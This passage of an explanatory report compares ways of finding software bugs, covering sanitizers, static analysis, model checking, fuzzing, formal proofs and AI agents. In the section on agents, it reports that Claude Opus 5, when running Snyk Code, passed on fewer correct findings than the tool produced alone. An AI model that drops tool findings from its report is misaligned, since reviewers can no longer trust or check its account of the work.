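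Later experiments didn't confirm that reading works best. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Three Defect-Detection Techniques*, Kamsties and Lott (1995) found that students did about equally well with all three techniques and worked fastest with functional testing. In *Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques*, Wood, Roper and colleagues (1997) found that the best technique depended on the program and its faults, and that combining techniques caught more faults than using one alone. Some of that gain may come just from having a second person look at the program.

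### Four kinds of check on 8,918 C++ programs

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic tools on a much larger scale. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) attempted 851 programming-contest tasks three times each, producing 7,223 usable programs. The researchers added 1,695 human solutions that the contests had accepted. These models are far behind today's best, so their error rates don't describe current AI-written code, but the disagreements between the tools are still informative.

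The researchers used four kinds of check:

- the public tests for each task
- two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy
- AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, running on the same test inputs
- ESBMC, a bounded model checker, which followed each loop for up to ten steps and stopped after 60 seconds

| Share of programs flagged | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers (of programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
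| cppcheck | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| clang-tidy | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| ESBMC (of programs it could decide) | 57% | 60% |

Whether the AI programs appear less safe therefore depends on the tool. The sanitizers flagged them 3.6 times as often as the human programs, while cppcheck showed no such gap. Clang-tidy flagged the human programs about twice as often as the AI programs, and ESBMC flagged them slightly more often.

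Most of cppcheck's warnings were about code quality, such as a value that the program stores but never uses. Longer programs got more warnings. After adjusting for length, the AI programs had lower odds of a warning than the human-written ones. A team that accepted code based on these warnings would have favored the AI programs, even though they had more memory errors and overflows.

The sanitizer gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the programs. The human programs were solutions that a contest had accepted, while the AI programs were unfiltered attempts. Only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones. After adjusting for the share of tests passed, the AI programs still had about twice the human programs' odds of a sanitizer error.

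Among programs that passed every test, however, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 AI programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human programs (3.6%). So a programmer who discarded every failing program would not have seen more errors in the AI code than in the human code. That may be because the remaining AI programs mostly solve easier tasks.

These 41 programs also show that a better oracle can find errors without new inputs. They gave the right output on every test, yet the sanitizers found an error while running the same inputs. For example, a program can read past the end of an array and never use the wrong value in its answer. The same read might crash it on another computer or with another compiler.

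### Why the tools agreed less often than chance

The sanitizers and ESBMC both check for integer overflow and memory errors, so one might expect them to flag many of the same programs. There were 4,962 programs that compiled and had tests to run. The sanitizers flagged 657 of these and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were in both groups. If the two sets of flags had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

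657 × 1,280 / 4,962 ≈ 169

The sanitizers left 1,160 of ESBMC's programs unflagged, and ESBMC left 537 of theirs. It would be wrong to read these as two counts of missed bugs, because ESBMC often gave no answer at all. This is what happened to the 657 programs that the sanitizers flagged:

| ESBMC's result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Found a violation | 120 |
| Found no violation within the loop limit | 99 |
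| Ran out of time | 290 |
| Couldn't read the program | 145 |
| Stopped with an error | 3 |

ESBMC failed to decide 438 of the 657 programs that the sanitizers flagged (67%), but only about 55% of the programs they didn't flag. This explains most of the missing overlap. Among the 2,162 programs that ESBMC did decide, the sanitizers flagged 219 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. If the two sets of results were independent, the expected overlap would be 219 × 1,280 / 2,162, or about 130 programs. The actual overlap was 120, and the difference could be due to chance.

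Even so, tools that check for similar errors should agree more often than chance, and ESBMC and the sanitizers did not. ESBMC flagged 55% of the decided programs in which the sanitizers had found an error and 60% of those in which they hadn't, so a flag from ESBMC was no evidence that the program would misbehave on the tests.

One reason is that ESBMC checked inputs that the tasks rule out. Gemma's solution to one task reads a list length `n` and later calculates `n - 1`. ESBMC reported an overflow when `n` is −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer, but no list has a negative length. Running the program with that value would also stop it before the subtraction, because C++ can't create a list of that size. Integer overflow accounted for 61% of ESBMC's findings across the whole collection.

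If the programmer stated the limits on `n` as an assumption, the checker could ignore inputs outside them. Without those limits, nobody knows how many of the 1,160 programs have a bug that a user could trigger. Some probably do, because the public tests cover only a few of the allowed inputs.

ESBMC also missed a real overflow in one of the 99 programs where it reported no violation. The program has a loop that repeatedly subtracts a number's smallest divisor and counts the steps in a 32-bit integer. An even number shrinks by 2 each step, so one above about 4.3 billion takes more than 2^31 steps and overflows the counter. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reported this on three of the eight tests. ESBMC followed the loop for only ten steps, and its settings didn't make it report that the loop might continue. It returned "SUCCESS", which someone could easily mistake for a proof that the program is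 safe.

Small details of the set-up had large effects. At first, ESBMC couldn't read 90% of the human programs, mainly because most of them load C++'s libraries with one shortcut line that conflicts with ESBMC's own versions. Replacing that line and making two other harmless edits cut the unreadable share to 22%. ESBMC then reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs, up from 7%, but still on only about a third of the AI ones, so its results for the two groups cover different kinds of program.

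Doubling both the loop limit and the time limit reduced the number of violations ESBMC found in the unedited programs from 1,103 to 832, because deeper searches left more programs undecided. Timeouts also depend on how busy the computer is, and two runs with identical settings gave different results for 537 programs.

### How two miss rates combine

Suppose one method misses 40% of bugs and another misses 30%. Their separate rates don't determine how many bugs will get past both:

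| Relation between the misses | Bugs missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12 |
| They coincide as often as possible | 30 |

If the two methods miss bugs independently, adding the second cuts the number of missed bugs from 40 to 12. If their misses overlap as much as possible, adding the second cuts the number only to 30, and the first catches nothing that the second misses.

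Two methods that work separately can still miss the same bugs, because some bugs are hard for both. Suppose each method misses 10% of easy bugs and 50% of hard ones, and half the bugs are hard. Each method then misses 30% of all bugs. If their misses were independent overall, 9% of bugs would get past both. But if their misses are independent only within each group, 1% of easy bugs and 25% of hard ones get past both, which is 13% of all bugs.

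Three comparisons from earlier sections reported both the separate and the combined results, so it is possible to see where real pairs fall:

| Pair of methods | Bugs or faulty programs | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code and Claude's security review | 108 | 19 | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| SAFuzz and model-written unit tests | 336 | 110 | 173 | 69 | 57 |
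| Property-based and example tests | 16 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.6 |

In each case, more bugs got past both methods than would have if the methods missed bugs independently, but fewer than got past the better method alone. The Snyk vulnerabilities and the 16 edge-case bugs are small samples, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Still, a team that multiplies its methods' miss rates will probably underestimate how many bugs get past all of them.

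Methods can also miss the same errors because of how people combine them. For example, reviewers who saw GPT-4's comments first concentrated on the code it had commented on.

In the SWE-ABS figures, about 20% of patches that passed the original tests were wrong. Suppose a second check misses half of all wrong patches and never rejects a correct one. If its misses are independent of the tests' misses, then by Bayes' rule about 11% of the patches that pass both checks are wrong. If it misses every wrong patch that the tests missed, the figure stays at about 20%.

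False alarms add up as well. If two methods independently flag 5% and 10% of correct programs, together they will flag 14.5%. Rejecting only the programs that both methods flag would lower this to 0.5%, but then a bug missed by either method gets through, which is why CodeQL and Semgrep caught less when both had to flag a problem.

### A proof and a fuzzer that miss the same bug

A proof and a fuzz test have very different strengths, but they can share a blind spot if they use the same harness. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, illustrate this with a small library that they constructed. A program opens a block of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The important lines of the reading function look roughly like this:

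```c
if (len > total) len = total;      // should be total - pos
memcpy(out, data + pos, len);      // copy len bytes from position pos
pos += len;
```

The variable `pos` records how much the caller has already read. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and the caller asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read is fine. The second starts at position 40 and copies another 40 bytes, so it runs 16 bytes past the end.

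The library's fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. Because `pos` is always 0 when the harness reads, the faulty line works, and a fuzzer could run this harness for years without finding the bug. The method that Anthropic and Theorem used on 123 libraries would also miss the bug. It would prove, correctly, that the harness never crashes on any input under 64 MB, but the bug would still affect any program that reads in smaller pieces.

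A property-based test might find this bug quickly if it read the data in pieces of random size and checked that they joined up to give the original. A reviewer might also notice that the comparison ignores `pos`. Both methods would find this bug because they cover a second read, although neither is stronger than a proof in general.

Lim and colleagues propose proving theorems about a different kind of harness, one that turns the input bytes into a sequence of calls in any allowed order. A single theorem then covers every correct use of the library. The harness has to exclude misuse, such as reading from data the program has already closed, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. AI agents work out the allowed orders from the code and documentation, so they could get a rule wrong.

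They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges for other researchers. The proofs are harder because they must cover call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. Their example shows that this kind of proof can miss a bug, but not how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug.

### Testing production code against a proved model

Amazon Web Services combines proof and testing in Cedar, a language for permission rules such as "customers may view their own orders". Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, for example that Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it. They wrote the production version in Rust. To check that the two versions give the same answers, they run both on large numbers of randomly generated rules and requests.

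*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) reports that writing the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the part that checks whether rules make sense before anyone uses them. Random testing exposed another 21, some by comparing the model with the production code and others through property-based tests of parts that the model leaves out. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the tests covered more of the system. The proofs find mistakes in the design, and the comparison finds places where the production code departs from it.

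Like other proofs about a copy of the code, this one guarantees nothing about the Rust code itself. But the model, unlike an ordinary second program, gives a reliable expected answer for every generated input.

A proved program can also expose bugs in somebody else's code. Linux can run small programs inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, but must first make sure they are safe. One approach is for each program to come with a certificate that the kernel can check. *Keel* (2026) describes a certificate checker with a proof that it accepts only valid reasoning. Its developers ran it alongside an unproved checker from a system called BCF on about 64 million altered certificates.

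They inspected every step that BCF's checker accepted and Keel rejected. Each one either exposed a bug in BCF's checker or was a valid step that Keel doesn't support. The fuzzing found five bugs in BCF's checker, two of which no other method had found. Three of the five could make the checker use an invalid memory address, which is a serious error inside a kernel. A 180-byte certificate was enough to cause such an error.

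The developers fuzzed their own proved checker for a different reason, to test an assumption in its proof. The proof assumes that the C code, once compiled, will behave as a formal description of C predicts. Running the compiled program tests this, much as fuzzing lean-zip tested Lean's runtime.

Large projects may also need several provers. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes four verification tools that now run automatically on changes to Rust's standard library. Bounded model checking suits simple code that makes little use of dynamically allocated memory. Code with many pointers needs a tool that can reason about structures of any size. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 harnesses by hand for Kani, a bounded model checker, and more than 50 proofs for another tool, VeriFast.

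It makes sense to run the methods that take less effort first. Andrews and Zhang tested each Lean copy before the proofs, and Category Labs asks for counterexamples first.

### Agents that run the tools themselves

An AI agent can combine methods without a person running each one. When the agent by Maaz and colleagues tests a Python package, Hypothesis supplies a failing input that anyone can replay, while the agent guesses what the code should do and whether the failure matters. If the agent misunderstands the code's purpose, that mistake can affect both the test and the diagnosis.

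When Claude Opus 5 ran Snyk Code, it reported fewer correct findings than Snyk Code did alone, so giving an agent another tool doesn't always improve its results. Keeping the tool's original findings beside the agent's report would be safer, because a person or another program could see which ones the agent dropped.

Agents can also find bugs without any automatic oracle. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find violations of a program's unwritten rules. Such violations seldom cause a crash. The simplest methods worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the two most successful as agentic code review, in which a model reads the source for flaws, and informal proof. In an informal proof, the model tries to show that the program is correct, and any step it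 can't justify points to a possible bug.

Claude found a five-line Rust program that reads memory after the computer has freed it. Rust's compiler is supposed to reject such programs unless the programmer switches off its protections, but it had accepted this one for more than seven years. Claude also found over 100 flaws in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs are safe to run in the kernel.

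An informal proof is useful for finding bugs but can't establish that there are none. If the proof fails, the model can write a test program to confirm the problem. But no proof checker has examined a proof that seems to succeed, so it may be wrong, as Claude Opus 4.8's proof sketch for Monad's faulty fee check was.

### The six methods side by side

The costs in this table are for checking one program or change, and they assume that the tools are already in place.

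| Method | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | False alarms | Cost | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Wrong answers on chosen inputs; old bugs that return | Cases nobody chose; misreadings that the code and tests share | Wrong expected values, common when a model writes tests for existing code | Low | The program gave the expected answers on these inputs |
| Property-based testing | Wrong answers on inputs nobody thought of | Inputs the generator rarely produces; wrong behaviour that the rule allows | Rules that the program was never meant to follow | Low to moderate, since someone has to find good rules | No generated input broke the rule |
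| Fuzzing | Crashes, hangs and, with sanitizers, memory errors and overflows | Wrong answers, unless the harness checks them; timing errors; bugs that need very large inputs | Few with a sound harness, many with a faulty one | Computer time, plus the work of writing a harness | No input so far caused a failure the tools can detect |
| Static analysis | Known risky patterns; untrusted data that reaches a dangerous operation | Rules specific to one program, such as who may see an order | Often a third to a half of warnings | Usually minutes of computer time, plus sorting the warnings | The tool found no match; for a sound tool, the program has no bug of that kind |
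| Human review | Code that solves the wrong problem; breaches of unwritten rules | Missing checks and subtle logic errors, especially outside the reviewer's knowledge | Varies with the reviewer, and few studies measure it | A skilled person's time for every change | One person saw no reason to reject the code |
| Formal verification | Any breach of the specification, on every input it covers | Errors in the specification, the trusted base or code outside the proof | A proof attempt can fail on correct code | High, but falling quickly as models write the proofs | The program meets the specification if the trusted base is right |
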